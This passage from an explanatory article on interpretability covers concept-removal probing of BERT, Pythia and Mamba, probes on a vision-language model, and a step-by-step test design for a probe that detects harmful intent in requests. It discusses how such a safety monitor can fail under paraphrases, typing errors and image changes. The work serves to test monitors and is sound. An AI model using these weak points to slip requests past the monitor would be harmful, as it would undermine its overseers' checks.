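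The phrase result applies to the last layer and to words that BERT can see. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Removing too much or too little

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties, comparing the original removal method with mean projection, which uses the average state of each class to find one direction per class. The table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

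| Property removed | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the properties, the original method lowered accuracy less than random removal did, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used them. The method had applied more than 760 projections to states of 768 numbers, which left little information of any kind. Mean projection removed at most 45 directions and still lowered accuracy much more than random removal did. This supports the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but with much smaller effects than those measured with the original method. LEACE, a related method that is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear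 information about a property, gave similar results.

Removing a single direction, by contrast, can leave the information in place. Jiang trained small models on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states, and it was as accurate as the old one. In one case accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Because the information was still there, the effect of the removal on the model's answers, whether large or small, could not show whether the model needed it.

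Jiang then removed up to 256 directions from two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On the odd-or-even task, this reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89%, respectively, while removing as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had suggested that this information hardly mattered. In most runs of the pretrained models, a new probe could still partly detect the property after the larger removal, so the losses are probably underestimates.

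Retraining a probe after removing the original probe's direction tests whether the target feature can still be decoded. Removing random directions for comparison helps show whether the removal took out too much. Neither check ensures that only the target feature is removed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even under conditions designed to favour the probe, the probe puts some weight on other features, so removing its direction also removes part of them.

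### Arrows a model can encode but not report

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) provide an example from VLMs in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B drawings of five lettered shapes connected by arrows. The model named the colour of shape A correctly 95.5% of the time. But it identified the direction of the arrow between A and B in only 53.9% of drawings, and correctly judged whether a path led from A to B in 55.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

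Linear probes could nevertheless decode both properties from the model's hidden states. They decoded the arrow's direction well from the question's tokens, up to the last layer, but decoded paths only slightly better than chance. The path result is less convincing because Yoshida and colleagues tested many layers and positions and counted any accuracy above 50% as a success, so some probes would pass by luck.

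A training experiment supports the arrow result. Yoshida and colleagues trained small adapters in the language model on 4,900 examples and left the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy on arrow direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%, while the probes' accuracy stayed about the same. Since the vision encoder didn't change, its output must already have contained the direction in some form. But the trained model doesn't necessarily use the same linear signal as the probes, since it may have learned to work out the direction from several patches.

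On flowcharts, the model answered the direction question correctly exactly half the time, and probes could decode the direction from the question's tokens only in the middle layers. The signal may therefore fade before the output in some pictures. Fading cannot explain the failure on the simpler drawings, where the signal lasted through the final layer.

Yoshida and colleagues also replaced the hidden state with an average one wherever a probe beat chance, and compared the effect with replacing the same number of states at random positions. In a middle layer of the vision encoder, the targeted replacements lowered accuracy on the shape of A by 46.7 percentage points more than the random ones did. The test could show nothing about arrow direction because the model was already close to guessing. Replacing a whole state also deletes everything else it contains, so the result shows that these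 patches matter but not that the model uses the direction the probe found.

A perfect score does not prove that a probe detects the intended feature. On patches that showed a coloured shape, the first probes of Yoshida and colleagues reached 100% accuracy by using the colour of the patch, regardless of whether shape A was there. Yoshida and colleagues solved this by adding drawings without an A, for which the correct output was that the shape was absent.

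### When one format is enough

A probe meant for one fixed prompt format only needs to work with that format. If a developer always places the same text after the user's message and reads the hidden state at the last token of that text, it doesn't matter whether the probe would fail after different text. Yu and Lee's dog-breed probe did badly when one verb in the question changed, but someone who always asks the original question could still use it. A researcher who only wants to know whether a property is decodable under one prompt doesn't need to test others.

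Training a probe to work across many formats can also make it worse on a single format, because it may have to give up a cue that is useful only there. But David and colleagues trained a probe on misspelt prompts without making it worse on clean ones, so this loss is not inevitable.

The argument covers only what the developer controls. Users still choose their own words and pictures within the fixed format, so the probe must still work on paraphrases, typing errors and compressed images. A change to the system prompt or the model requires a new test. Success in one format supports a claim about decoding in that format, not the much stronger claim that the model recognises harmful intent.

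### A test design

Suppose a developer wants to test a probe for harmful intent in a VLM that receives a photograph and a request. The following design would separate the claims:

1. Collect matched harmful and harmless items, and make the same variants of each: shifted and compressed photographs, paraphrases, and requests with typing errors. Ask people to check that a sample of the variants keep their labels.

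2. Keep all variants of an item on one side of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe may recognise a photograph from its training data in a shifted copy. To check the split, give each item a random label that its variants share, and train a probe on these labels. If it beats chance on the test items, information has leaked between the two sides.

3. Choose the layer and token without using the test items. A fixed image patch is a poor choice, because content moves between patches. When Yoshida and colleagues placed shape A elsewhere in the drawing, the patches from which probes could read its colour moved with it. The last prompt token avoids this problem.

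4. Record the answer and the margin for every variant. If the model writes freely, decide beforehand what counts as the same answer, such as refusing or complying. Report the results both for variants with unchanged answers and for all variants, because those with unchanged answers probably have larger margins than the rest.

5. Report drift as a share of the control distance at the same position, and measure movement along the probe direction p with

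 r = p · (h′ − h) / (s₊ − s₋)

 where s₊ and s₋ are the probe's average scores for the original harmful and harmless items. At r = 0.5, an average harmless item has moved halfway towards the average harmful one. Report the mean and spread of r for each group. Equal means with little spread would point to a shared shift, which is easy to correct.

6. Set the threshold on original items outside the test set, for example at 1% false alarms, and keep it for every variant. Report detections and false alarms alongside the AUC. With 1,000 harmless test items, one would expect only about ten false alarms, give or take three, so small changes in the rate mean little.

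7. Compare the frozen probe with a retrained one, and with a probe trained on every kind of variant except the one in the test. Give all three the same number of training examples, so that a difference in data cannot explain the result.

8. Intervene at the layer the probe reads. In the run on a variant, restore only the state's component along p to its original value and measure the change in the margin. Then restore everything except that component. If only the second change affects the margin, the drift that matters to the answer lies outside the probe direction. To test whether the model uses harmful intent at all, remove directions until a newly trained probe can no longer read it, and compare the effect with removing as many random ones. This requires a task on which the model does clearly better than guessing. The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector, which Jiang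 found is easy to get wrong: for Pythia, standard software returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation, while an intervention on that layer changes it before.
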